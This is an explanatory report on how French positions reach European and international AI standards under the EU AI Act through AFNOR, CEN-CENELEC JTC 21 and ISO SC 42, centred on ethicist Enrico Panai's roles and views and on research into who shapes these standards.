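# Enrico Panai and French AI standardisation through AFNOR

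## How a French position reaches a European or international AI standard

Enrico Panai is an AI ethicist working in France. He sits on the artificial intelligence committee of AFNOR, the French standards body, and convenes a European working group that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. The Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in education, critical infrastructure or the courts, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Most people in France who want to help write those standards go through AFNOR.

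### Harmonised standards and the Commission's request

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but the incentive is the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the system then has to disprove its conformity. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so an annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the Act's requirements.

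Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, called this effect "quasi-regulatory" in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French AI association. She also reported the standing objection to it, which is that private bodies write these texts outside any open democratic process and usually charge for access to them.

The Commission published a draft of its standardisation request in December 2022, while the Act was still a bill. It named ten subjects:

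- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

The Commission revised the request in 2025, after the Act had become law, and its list still has the same ten subjects.

The work went to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, on 1 June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries in five working groups. Panai convenes WG 4, which covers foundational and societal aspects. The committee's international counterpart is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. AFNOR follows both through one national committee, the CN IA, which develops the French positions.

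### Who speaks for France

AFNOR's general rulebook, *Règles pour la normalisation française* (2017), predates JTC 21 and covers every field. Under its rules, a national committee is made up of individuals mandated by companies, public bodies, associations or other interested parties. Any interested party can take part, though AFNOR may charge for this, and the committee works by consensus. Members who speak on its behalf must support its decisions, including those they argued against.

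From the CN IA a French expert can move into several European or international roles, with different duties towards the committee at home.

| Role | Who appoints | Duty towards the CN IA |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate to a JTC 21 or SC 42 meeting | The CN IA, for one meeting at a time | Defends the French positions under a mandate and shows no public disagreement with the rest of the delegation |
| Expert in a working group | The CN IA chooses, AFNOR registers the name | Works in a personal capacity, but takes account of the CN IA's recommendations and reports back in French |
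| Convenor of a working group | The parent committee, from a name AFNOR submits with the CN IA's agreement | Stays impartial, and starts no action contrary to the CN IA's positions |
| Project leader for one standard | The parent committee, from a name AFNOR submits with the CN IA's agreement | Belongs to the CN IA and brings the project to completion |

The working group expert has the most ambiguous position. The European rules (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) also have experts serve "in a personal capacity". They add that experts should know their national positions, because a draft that ignores those positions risks rejection later. A French expert may therefore argue a personal view in the group, but an expert who leaves the CN IA also loses their working group seat.

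A convenor's independence has a similar limit. JTC 21 appoints convenors for up to six years, with possible three-year extensions, and makes them responsible for the proper conduct of the work. AFNOR's added clause stops a French convenor from starting a campaign against the CN IA's position, which matters for someone like Panai who sits on both bodies. But the clause doesn't give the convenor a mandate to promote that position, and a convenor's public statements count as the French position only if the CN IA has adopted them.

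### From first draft to final vote

The working group writes the text and sends successive drafts to JTC 21. AFNOR recommends showing the first available version to the national committee, so that French comments can arrive early. When JTC 21's chair judges that the members have reached consensus, the draft goes to public enquiry. If they do not reach consensus, a majority of the members can still send it there. The enquiry lasts twelve weeks, or sixteen if a member asks before it opens, and each national body comments and votes.

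In France, AFNOR posts the draft on its website for free, usually for six weeks. Anyone who gives a name and an email address can comment. The committee must treat outsiders' comments the same as members' and mark each one as accepted, rejected with a reason, or noted with an explanation. It then invites the outsiders who commented to help settle the French vote and the table of comments that goes to CEN. This is by far the best opportunity in the procedure for someone without a seat on the CN IA to take part.

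JTC 21 must decide how to handle every comment, and may hand the work back to the working group. If the enquiry vote was positive and JTC 21 accepts no technical change, it can publish directly. Otherwise the members hold an eight-week formal vote. They cannot attach conditions to their votes, and they must justify a "no". Their remaining comments wait for the next revision, so a French objection first raised at this stage comes too late to change the wording.

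The French state can also influence the formal vote, apart from any seat its ministries hold on the CN IA. AFNOR consults the interministerial delegate for standards, who can oppose the text's approval as a French standard if, for instance, it conflicts with French law or the government's standards policy. AFNOR takes any such opposition into account when it votes.

After publication, the Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Commission officials have already attended plenary and working group meetings as observers, but they do not draft the standard.

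### What a French "no" can stop

JTC 21 assigns each project to either CEN or CENELEC, and the two count votes differently. The cover of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry draft on quality management, addresses the text to CEN's members, which points to CEN's method. A standard passes in CEN if it meets two conditions:

1. At least 55% of the votes cast are in favour.
2. The countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.

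Abstentions drop out of both sums. (CENELEC asks for a simple majority of votes and 71% of a fixed set of weights.)

For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the EU and the European Economic Area. A positive result among the 29 is enough to adopt the standard. If the full membership approves but the 29 do not, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* treats the result as "pending".

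The following count among the 29 uses the population figures in the 2026 rules and assumes that every member votes and all others vote yes.

| Voting against | Votes in favour | Population in favour | Result of this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28 of 29 (96.6%) | 85.0% | Passes |
| France and Germany | 27 of 29 (93.1%) | 66.7% | Passes |
| France, Germany and Belgium | 26 of 29 (89.7%) | 64.1% | Fails |

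France cannot block a standard alone, and even France and Germany together cannot block one if every other country approves it. Adding a country as small as Austria would be enough, though Bulgaria would be too small. France and Germany could also block the text by themselves if Italy abstained, because they would then hold 38% of the population counted.

Even a "no" from all three countries would leave the result pending, because the text would still pass among all 34 members, with 73.9% of the population behind it. After a formal vote, JTC 21 would have two weeks to seek an agreement before the matter went to CEN's Technical Board, which supervises the committees. If the Board found no consensus either, the EU and EEA members would decide by another weighted vote, in which the three could block the standard by voting no again. At the enquiry stage, CEN can wait for the formal vote instead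 of escalating a pending result.

When a standard passes both vote counts over French opposition, AFNOR must still publish it as a French standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

ISO and IEC do not weight votes by population, so France's vote counts as much as Luxembourg's. ISO/IEC (1994) required approval by 75% of the national bodies voting in their joint information technology committee, the parent of SC 42. The current ISO/IEC Directives require two thirds of the participating members' votes to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be negative, excluding abstentions. With 30 votes cast, eight countries voting against a draft would block it under the second condition.

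### Moving a text between ISO and CEN

The Vienna Agreement, which CEN and ISO concluded in 1991 and revised in 2001, coordinates these two systems. CENELEC and IEC have an equivalent, the Frankfurt Agreement. Before starting a European standard, CEN must check whether an acceptable international standard exists or whether ISO could develop one. If one exists, CEN can adopt the ISO text. If ISO could develop one, ISO leads the drafting and the two organisations run their approvals in parallel, so AFNOR votes on the same text twice, as a member of both ISO and CEN.

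A French proposal can therefore pass through SC 42 into the standards that support European law. This route involves a wider negotiation, with countries outside Europe that have no AI Act to support. It also leaves Europe with less control afterwards, because ISO and IEC carry out the periodic review of an adopted text.

JTC 21 has used both routes. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the quality management draft, a "home-grown" European text, with prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which shares its text with the international standard. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, but it found that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing standard on AI management systems, did not fit. Its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

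### Public texts and closed papers

Outsiders can follow only part of this process. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work, and AFNOR's experts may share papers and accounts of debates only with their own organisation and those they represent. During a ballot, members may not discuss the text formally in official meetings or circulate their positions through the official IT tools. The report on a formal vote goes to the members and the Technical Board. In France, codes replace names in the table of enquiry comments, and the completed table goes to the committee and the commenters.

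Anyone can read the rulebooks, JTC 21's work programme and, while the French enquiry is open, the enquiry drafts. Standards catalogues list the dates of each stage, and a JTC 21 task group publishes a newsletter with help from the European Trade Union Confederation. These sources do not normally show how France voted or which sentence a French expert proposed. That information mostly comes out when AFNOR or an expert chooses to describe it, and such accounts are hard to check.

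In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the bodies that write EU AI standards. Her office published the request as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The timetable

The standards bodies missed the 31 January 2025 deadline in the Commission's draft request. CEN and CENELEC then adopted exceptional measures to deliver by the last quarter of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, these included publishing drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

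The EU also extended the legal deadlines through a simplification law agreed in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act takes full effect that year. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

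EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. It supports Article 17 of the Act. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects, WG 2, drafted it, and it was submitted to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18286*. Although a shortcut was available, the standard went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, three days before the original high-risk deadline. If the EU had kept that deadline, companies would have had a published standard for only one of the ten subjects, and no standard would have been cited for any of them.

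Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October 2026. It was the first AI Act standard to be cited there. Because of the citation, a provider that follows the standard can now claim the presumption of conformity for the quality management requirements it covers.

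## Enrico Panai's roles and public views on AI standards

EN 18286 came from WG 2. Panai's group, WG 4, is responsible for five of the other subjects in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

Panai is an Italian who trained in philosophy and has worked in France as a consultant since 2007. In the podcast interview *97. Running faster with Enrico Panai* (Byford and Panai, 2025), he recalled that he sometimes had to fight his philosophy professors to let him take computing exams. He founded BeEthical.be, which advises large companies on AI and data ethics, and he teaches at Emlyon Business School, ISEP in Paris and the Catholic University in Milan. According to the University of Malta's notice for a talk he gave in May 2025, *The Ethics and Politics of AI*, he has been president of the Association of AI Ethicists since 2022. He also translated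 Luciano Floridi's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* into French, according to Enel's short biography, *Enrico Panai*.

### Posts and funding

Panai's biographies give different titles for his standards work and rarely include start dates. Two undated pages help complete the list of titles. Shiv Nadar University's *Seminar on Why Ethics is relevant for AI algorithm compliance* announces a talk, and StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* contains his fellowship proposals.

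| Post | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the CN IA | By February 2025 | Byford and Panai |
| Participant in AFNOR's ethics committee on AI | Undated | StandICT.eu |
| Co-convenor on AI-enhanced nudging, JTC 21 | Undated | Shiv Nadar University |
| Co-chair on the competences of AI ethicists, JTC 21 | By May 2025 | University of Malta |
| Convenor of WG 4, JTC 21 | By February 2025 | Byford and Panai |
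| Contributor to SC 42's WG 3, on trustworthiness | Undated | StandICT.eu |

AI-enhanced nudging means using AI to steer people's choices. JTC 21 normally assigns each standard a project leader, so "co-convenor" here probably means that Panai shared the lead of that one project. His role at ISO is also a little unclear. He told Byford in an interview that he leads a European group and does "exactly the same" at ISO, but his fellowship texts mention SC 42's WG 3 without listing a leading post for him there.

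StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that gives fellowships to experts who work on standards. Its page on Panai lists six proposals but doesn't give the amounts. The first covered nudging, ethicists' competences and a roadmap for AI ethics. He wrote in a statement for StandICT.eu about that fellowship that companies hesitated to take up AI ethics because the profession had no standard competences. The latest fellowship directly supports his convenorship of WG 4. This support probably matters a good deal to an independent consultant with no large employer to pay for his time.

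He also has a professional interest in the results. WG 4's programme includes a standard on the competences of AI ethicists, and Panai sells AI ethics advice and heads an association of AI ethicists. He openly told Byford that he and some colleagues set out to create a profession that companies and public administrations would recognise, because companies could not tell professional ethicists from activists. His interest doesn't make the standard a bad one, since people who know a trade usually write its standards, but it is a reason to look closely at who else took part in drafting it.

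### What a convenor can influence

As a convenor, Panai has to stay impartial, unlike a French delegate, who argues for France. For example, if the CN IA wanted the human oversight standard to require a second reviewer for certain decisions, and Germany's experts objected, a French delegate at a JTC 21 meeting would defend the proposal under a mandate. A French expert in WG 4 could propose the wording and argue for it. Panai would have to give the German objection as fair a hearing as the French proposal, then look for a text that both sides could accept.

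In practice, a convenor still has some influence. They can affect the order of business, how long the group spends on a comment, and when a disagreement counts as settled. The group also tends to consider compromises the convenor proposes. These powers matter most when the experts are tired or divided, and an outsider would struggle to detect their use in the published text.

The limits of Panai's role are clearer, because other people draft the standards and vote on them. In *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond* (2026), JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, counted about 200 experts working directly in the committee and more than 1,000 at national level. The national bodies also provide the secretariats. In slides from 2024, Danish Standards called its own position "central" because it was secretary to JTC 21 and three of the working groups. The slides also list AFNOR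 as holding a secretariat, which is an institutional role for France, separate from Panai's post.

### Ethics where the rules run out

Panai's main argument starts from the difference between ethics and compliance. When companies began to pay him as an ethicist, most treated the two as the same. He told Byford that a company can comply with the law and with standards and still do something ethically unacceptable. He began working on standards partly so that he would know what he was talking about when he told clients this.

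Panai finds ethics in the AI Act's "adjectives and adverbs", such as "acceptable" and "sufficient". Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a particular system, and he says there will never be a universal number. He would have a board of competent people set the threshold. In his view, the ethicist should make sure that the company has the right information, a good rationale and no internal conflict of interest, but should not make the judgement for the company. He argues that ethicists are no better at moral judgement than anyone else, and that someone who has taken a position will defend it and stop listening.

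In his abstract for the University of Malta, Panai wrote that AI introduces areas of "high uncertainty" and that AI ethics is a crucial tool for reducing them. In his abstract for Shiv Nadar University, he attributed the added risk to AI systems' having some capacity to act and changing the informational environment that people live in. Their capacity to act makes it harder to assign responsibility, since people will not accept a machine as the one to blame.

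In the same interview he called transparency, human oversight, robustness and accuracy "proxy characteristics" that everybody cites to show that a system is ethical. His own group is writing standards on five subjects, including these four. He prefers a single principle, that no system should steal even a second of anyone's life. In his latest fellowship text he is much more confident about the standards, and promises to make accountability "enforceable rather than aspirational" and to give regulators "a verifiable benchmark". The two views are compatible if the benchmark covers how a company measures and documents accuracy, but not if it is meant to determine how much accuracy is enough.

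### The limits of technical specification

Alessio Tartaro's doctoral thesis at the University of Sassari, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation* (academic year 2025/2026), which Panai co-supervised, examines the same adjectives in more detail. Tartaro argues that technical standards cannot supply the technical means to meet the Act's vague and contested requirements. Co-supervising the thesis does not commit Panai to this view. Tartaro is not an outside critic, having also presented the project on AI ethicists' competences in a webinar.

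Chapter 5 concentrates on the requirements that a high-risk system's remaining risk be "acceptable", its accuracy "appropriate", and its human oversight "commensurate" with the risks. Tartaro follows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in distinguishing vague words from contestable ones. A word is vague if its boundary is unclear, as with whether 27°C counts as hot. It is contestable if applying it also takes a value judgement, so that people who agree on all the facts can still disagree, as they do about what is fair. The three adjectives are both vague and contestable. Ho-Dac (2023) had already pointed out a related gap in the draft Act and the draft standardisation request, which both linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining the link.

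Standards often set numerical limits. The European toy standard, for example, limits climbazole, a preservative, to 0.2% of finger paint. Tartaro argues that this limit rests on toxicology, which has shared methods and an official scientific committee to apply them. He contrasts it with requiring a system that diagnoses melanoma to miss fewer than 13.6% of cases, the diagnostic error rate he takes from medical research. That limit would rest on a judgement about how much a missed cancer matters, and on the assumption that a machine may be used once it does as well as people.

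Medical devices raise a harder objection. EU law already requires their remaining risk to be "acceptable", and manufacturers manage to comply. Tartaro replies that this field has agreed methods for clinical investigation and more agreement about which trade-offs are tolerable. The reply is good, but it weakens his stronger claim. If the problem is that AI lacks mature methods, standards may improve as the field does, and he accepts that healthcare and the car industry could adapt the methods they have. Better measurement won't, however, resolve disagreement over values. The chapter makes both arguments, and shifts between saying that standards cannot do the job and that they cannot do it yet.

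So in practice, the decision moves to whoever assesses conformity. Depending on the system, that is either the provider or a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Tartaro imagines "DoctorLLM", a language model that advises physicians. Its provider would have to weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms and decide how much testing is enough before relying on the results. A cautious provider and a permissive one could reach very different answers and both formally comply.

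Panai also does not assume that outside checks would catch a bad answer. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified the French company PIP's breast implants on the basis of paperwork while PIP was filling them with substandard silicone. With narrow exceptions, the AI Act does not require assessors to test the system either.

Tartaro still gives standards a substantial job. They can set out processes for managing risk, methods for measuring accuracy and ways of organising oversight. He would add an "AI Act Compliance Case" to the technical documentation that the Act requires. In it the provider would:

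- identify the difficult decisions and the alternatives it considered
- name the values in conflict
- present its evidence, including the gaps
- justify the trade-offs it made

Standards would define the structure of this document and the accepted methods for producing evidence, such as tests for bias. The provider would still make the judgement, and authorities would review it. He admits that reviewing such cases would take far more work than checking a product against a specification, and that reviewers could disagree.

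Panai's argument holds up under this test, but in a narrower form. He and Tartaro agree that no standard can fix a universal threshold, and the compliance case closely resembles a written record of the deliberation that Panai wants an ethicist to organise. Such a process can reduce a company's uncertainty about how to reach and defend a decision, but it is much less useful to a hospital comparing two products whose makers set different thresholds.

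### "Voluntary" standards and small firms

Panai convenes one of the groups, but in his abstract for the University of Malta he concedes that defenders of the European system use "a relatively weak argument" when they answer critics by saying that nobody has to follow a harmonised standard. The abstract does not give his reasons. The usual one, given in a statement in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, is that the presumption of conformity is so valuable that most firms cannot practically ignore the standards.

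In the latest text for StandICT.eu, Panai describes the WG 4 standards as a single compliance route that would replace costly legal assessments in each member state. He argues that large companies can absorb regulatory uncertainty but small ones can't. Under earlier proposals, standards would also help small firms choose competent ethicists and suitable tools, and train their developers. If he is right about the costs, a small firm is even less free than a large one to reject the standard.

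The benefit is plausible, but he gives no cost figures, and he was writing under a heading that asked for the work's societal, economic or technological impacts. The AI Act is already a single law for the whole EU, so the saving would come from avoiding different national interpretations of it. Tartaro worries that national authorities may interpret "acceptable" and "appropriate" differently if standards leave the words open. Small firms would have the fewest lawyers and specialists to deal with those differences. How much the standards help them therefore depends on how many of the difficult questions the standards answer.

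### European positions at ISO

Panai's fourth argument, made to StandICT.eu, is that his convenorship keeps WG 4's work aligned with SC 42's, and that this "ensures that European positions influence the international baseline". Exporters would then not have to meet two conflicting sets of requirements.

"Ensures" is too strong, because WG 4's convenor has no vote in SC 42. Someone who works in both groups can still warn one that the other is about to define a term differently, or bring a European draft to the international experts early. This influence is plausible, though the fellowship text gives no example of an ISO clause that changed because of it. ISO wording can also enter European drafts in the same way.

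### How he speaks about France

Panai wants to bring European positions to ISO, and he also describes himself as European. "I'm an European guy," he told Byford, "I'm Italian living in France." In their conversation of nearly an hour, he talked about the European standards body, ISO and his consultancy, but never mentioned AFNOR or a French position on any standard. He mentioned French politics once, when he criticised a former president's slogan about working more to earn more.

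In his written texts, too, AFNOR appears in his biographies and in one list of committees in the StandICT.eu proposals, but he does not describe what the CN IA asked for, how France voted or where he disagreed with it. Patrick Bezombes has had a more public role for AFNOR. The trade publication ActuIA quoted him as chair of the French committee in its report on AFNOR's AI roadmap.

Panai has good reasons to say little. Committee papers are confidential, and a convenor who campaigned in public for the French position would find it harder to persuade other countries' experts that he was impartial. His hosts have also mostly invited him to talk about ethics. His public statements are poor evidence of what France wants.

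## What France has asked of AI standards, and who takes part

AFNOR and the French government have described their aims more openly than Panai has. In 2021 the state made AFNOR responsible for the standards part of a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), one of its programmes for funding innovation in strategic fields. This one aimed to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable, and a consortium called Confiance.ai worked on the technology. According to *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, an undated report by Hub France IA, an association of AI companies and users, AFNOR had to draw up a national strategy, gain more influence over the standards that mattered to France, and bring in small firms, start-ups and researchers.

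### The roadmap

AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations and published a roadmap with six axes:

- standards on trust in AI
- governance and management of AI
- supervision of AI systems and reporting
- competence of the bodies that certify them
- digital tools
- simpler access to standards and help in using them

The roadmap probably dates from 2022. Hub France IA dates it to March 2021, but also says its priorities were partly a response to the Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act, which the Commission did not propose until 21 April 2021. AFNOR would also have had to receive its mandate, consult 260 organisations and write the text in under three months if the March date were right. ActuIA ran an item on the Grand Défi on 25 April 2022, which is consistent with the later date but does not prove it.

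### The 2025-2030 strategy

France's current plan, the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, covers every field from drinking water to space, and its section on AI is only a few paragraphs long. The CCPN, the committee that steers French standardisation, drew up the plan. Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate for industry, argues in his foreword that whoever writes the standards shapes the markets.

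The CCPN promises that France will work actively on AI in both SC 42 and JTC 21. It wants international standards to include European ethical principles, and it wants France to lead the effort to add sustainability goals. It also wants AI standards to contain suitable requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights, so that French companies can comply with EU law more easily and compete better.

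These aims are broader than those in AFNOR's roadmap and harder to check, because almost any AI standard could count as a success for transparency. The roadmap named kinds of document that someone could write. The CCPN is more specific about industry, where it says France will propose new standards for the secure use of AI in production. From 2027, EU law will require outside certification of machine-learning systems that perform safety functions in machinery, and the CCPN found no harmonised standard for assessing how well such systems perform. A project to write such standards and set up a French certification body is under study.

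The CCPN also wants France to be able to produce a strategic standard in under twelve months by 2030. It points to foreign competition, including an American pilot project for drafting AI testing standards faster. EN 18286 took nine months to go from the start of its public enquiry to publication. At that pace, a twelve-month limit would leave three months to propose and draft the text.

AFNOR and the French railway standards bureau have proposed "flash standards" that would take six months to develop. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to a trial. The CCPN insists that faster work remain inclusive, but a shorter timetable would probably favour experts whose employers let them work on standards full time.

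### Office-holders

ActuIA quoted Patrick Bezombes as chair of the CN IA. He has also been vice-chair of JTC 21, and *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) listed him in that post in May 2024. Neither source shows who chairs the CN IA in 2026.

Lauriane Aufrant, a researcher at Inria, the national computing research institute, works on standards for systems that process human language. AFNOR's staff also promote the programme. In *Définir un cadre de confiance pour l'IA*, slides for an April 2025 conference, AFNOR's delegate for southern France and Corsica presented voluntary standards as a source of trust that supports the AI Act (Fauroux, 2025).

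### ISO texts and sector standards

France has not publicly chosen between writing European texts and adopting ISO ones. The CCPN wants to coordinate more closely with ISO and IEC but keep Europe's system of harmonised standards. It would use the international bodies to spread European principles. This approach works well if Europe has shaped the ISO text, but it doesn't settle what to do when an ISO text falls short of the AI Act.

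The choice matters because CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris, an engineering school, reported in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC.

France has also not chosen between general and sector-specific standards. The CCPN favours sector standards in its plans for machinery and factories, while France is helping to answer the Commission's request for general ones.

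In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) argues for focusing standards on specific sectors. The AI Act classifies high-risk systems by their use but gives them all the same obligations. The right technical requirement depends on the context, so people writing one standard for all these systems cannot be precise and instead use general language that repeats the law or older ethics charters. A standard for a single sector and technology could set stricter and more exact requirements.

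Gornet accepts that this would have drawbacks. The standards for the AI Act are supposed to be general, and when she wrote there was no time to start again before the deadline. Companies that work across sectors could also struggle with many separate standards. The extension to December 2027 has since eased the time pressure, but a company selling similar software to hospitals, banks and schools might still have to buy and apply several standards instead of one.

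### The outreach workshops

People were already complaining about the cost of standards when AFNOR and Hub France IA began an outreach project in October 2022 to recruit more participants. The project was supported by the start-up association France Digitale and was due to last 16 months. Its organisers wanted to explain AI standards, collect companies' needs and eventually get participants to help draft the texts. They openly described a national purpose, which included finding enough people to "defend our interests".

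The project recorded 251 attendances at nine online sessions between October 2022 and April 2023, with 46 at the launch meeting and 205 across eight themed workshops. Someone who came to five sessions is counted five times. The best-attended workshop, on how law and standards relate, drew 36 people, and one on risk in banking drew 10. Hub France IA does not report how many participants later joined the CN IA, which would be a better measure of success.

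The organisers rated how prepared the companies were, separating those that use AI systems from those that supply them.

| Subject | Users | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and responsibility | Low | Medium |
| Bias | Low | High |
| Regulation and data governance | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and transparency | Medium | Not rated |
| Environmental impact | Not rated | Low |

The ratings come from discussions among people who chose to attend, so they are a rough guide and may overstate how much French companies as a whole know about standards. Hub France IA rated users' knowledge of standards at nil, explaining that users do not need training in design standards because users are at the end of the supply chain. That explanation fits poorly with the project's aim of involving users as well as suppliers, since standards on transparency and human oversight determine what users will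 receive.

Suppliers feared a "colossal" effect on their business. They expected to need standards to be sure of complying with the Act, and said small firms would struggle to afford to buy and apply them. Participants also found it hard to work out which standards applied to them, and worried about gaps and overlaps between general and sector standards.

The organisers' recommendations included a catalogue of AI risks, criteria for trust that small firms could apply, and a definition of the skills an AI ethicist needs. French experts were already leading European work on trustworthiness and a risk catalogue, so the workshops may have confirmed existing priorities more than they set new ones.

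The CCPN has since promised small firms simpler and fairer access to standards, but it acknowledges that sales of standards help fund the French system. It calls a change in this business model inevitable without committing to free access. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Gornet points out that the ruling does not oblige the standards bodies to publish them all for free.

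### Who is in the room

Ho-Dac had already reported the objection that standards-making is undemocratic. Gornet studied who takes part and concluded that large multinational companies have too much influence.

She joined AFNOR in January 2023 and began attending meetings of WG 4, Panai's group, that June. As a member she could see its list of 218 registered experts, and she looked up their employers. France had 49 experts, almost twice Germany's 25. The United Kingdom had 20 and Italy 13. About three quarters of all members came from the private sector, and multinational companies alone accounted for almost a third.

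France's 49 registrations show strong interest, but they don't measure how much of the text French experts wrote. Many members only follow the work for their employers, and one expert told Gornet that about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's groups.

Gornet also interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024, conducting most of the interviews with Hélène Herman. The interviews lasted from half an hour to three hours and covered the same themes with varying questions. Six of the experts had a background in computer science, five in standards procedure, and five in the humanities or in representing groups such as consumers and workers. Ten of the 16 had registered through AFNOR. Gornet and Herman also published the study separately as *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024).

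Most interviewees agreed that the committee had too few active experts and that newcomers found its procedures hard to learn. They were more divided about money. Academics and small firms are exempt from membership fees, but academics still have to find time and travel money for work that brings little credit at a university, while large companies can assign whole teams.

Several experts described how multinationals can influence several countries' positions at once by registering staff with several national bodies. One expert recalled presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from seven countries object within ten seconds. The expert said all seven worked for the same company, under the same team leader. Others accused large companies of dragging out discussions or removing precise requirements until little substance remained in a standard.

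AFNOR's rule that experts must show their affiliations at its national meetings could help expose this, but Gornet found that they rarely do so. Even if they did, a consultant could name a consulting firm and leave out the client who is paying.

The interviewees also disagreed about ISO texts. Many of those who had worked on them wanted Europe to adopt them, which would save time and give companies a single standard to follow. Newer experts more often wanted to start afresh, because the ISO texts were not written for the AI Act. The French position on this question may therefore depend partly on who has time to attend the CN IA's meetings.

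Gornet's interviews are good evidence of how members experience the system, but weaker evidence of how often the abuses happen. She notes that the experts used the interviews mainly to defend their own positions. She also withheld the names of the companies they accused, so outsiders cannot check the stories. Because most of her interviewees came through AFNOR, she may have recorded French frustrations more fully than other countries'.

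### Replies from industry and the standards bodies

*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory based partly on interviews with more than ten participants, made a similar accusation and named Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google. In its written reply to the group, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry supplied most participants. It called this a "functional feature", saying that standards are highly technical and need industry's input. It also pointed to StandICT.eu's grants and said it had asked national authorities to take part directly.

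Company experts made much the same case to Gornet. One said that industry drives standardisation through its innovations and the people it can spare. Some experts from outside industry agreed that the companies' knowledge was necessary, and one warned that precise but badly chosen requirements could kill the industry. These are good reasons to include companies, but they don't justify letting one company speak through several national delegations.

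The standards bodies emphasise how many people take part, and Hallensleben (2025) attributed JTC 21's record size partly to the breadth of interests involved. The committee's size does not show who does the drafting, and figures on the mix of participants would be more useful. In January 2025 the Commission still had no official ones, but the task group that reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) was preparing some.

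France also has too few of its own companies taking part. One of Gornet's interviewees said that French firms generally don't know the value of standards, unlike German ones. Another complained that large companies spend tens of millions on making AI robust and then skip the meetings that will define robustness. The CCPN also warns that many current French experts, across all fields, are close to retirement. It proposes rewarding standards work in experts' careers and supporting investment in it through the research tax credit. The credit could help companies pay for staff time, but it would do little for university researchers who need money to travel to plenary meetings.

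## Five texts followed from French interest to published result

French interest that came before a similar European text does not prove that France caused the text, since other countries may have wanted the same thing. Better evidence would be a French project leader, French wording reused in the European text, or a change that followed a French comment, but little of this is public. The project pages for the five texts below name the responsible committee but not the project leader, so it is often unclear who led the drafting.

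### EN 18274: the competences of AI ethicists

The French workshops had recommended identifying AI ethicists' key competences and formalising their place in organisations. Hub France IA compared the role to that of the data protection officer, which EU privacy law requires many organisations to have. DIN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, a project page from the German standards body, dates the start of the European work to 19 June 2024 and places it in WG 4. Panai's title of co-chair suggests that he co-led the work, though no CEN page confirms this.

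The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), sets out eleven competences in two groups.

- **Governance:** ethics training and awareness, stakeholder management, distinguishing ethical from legal concerns, communication, and resource management
- **The life cycle of an AI system:** implementing AI ethics, assessing ethical and societal impact, ethics-based auditing, documentation and process quality, ethical reasoning, and mediation

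Each competence has an intended outcome and a list of the knowledge and skills it requires. For stakeholder management, an ethicist must know how to handle conflicts and which associations represent groups such as consumers, workers and children. Ethicists prove their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by showing they can do the work. The draft also recommends certain attitudes. It is meant to be used for certification but sets no levels of proficiency, so anyone who builds a certification scheme on it will have to decide what level to require.

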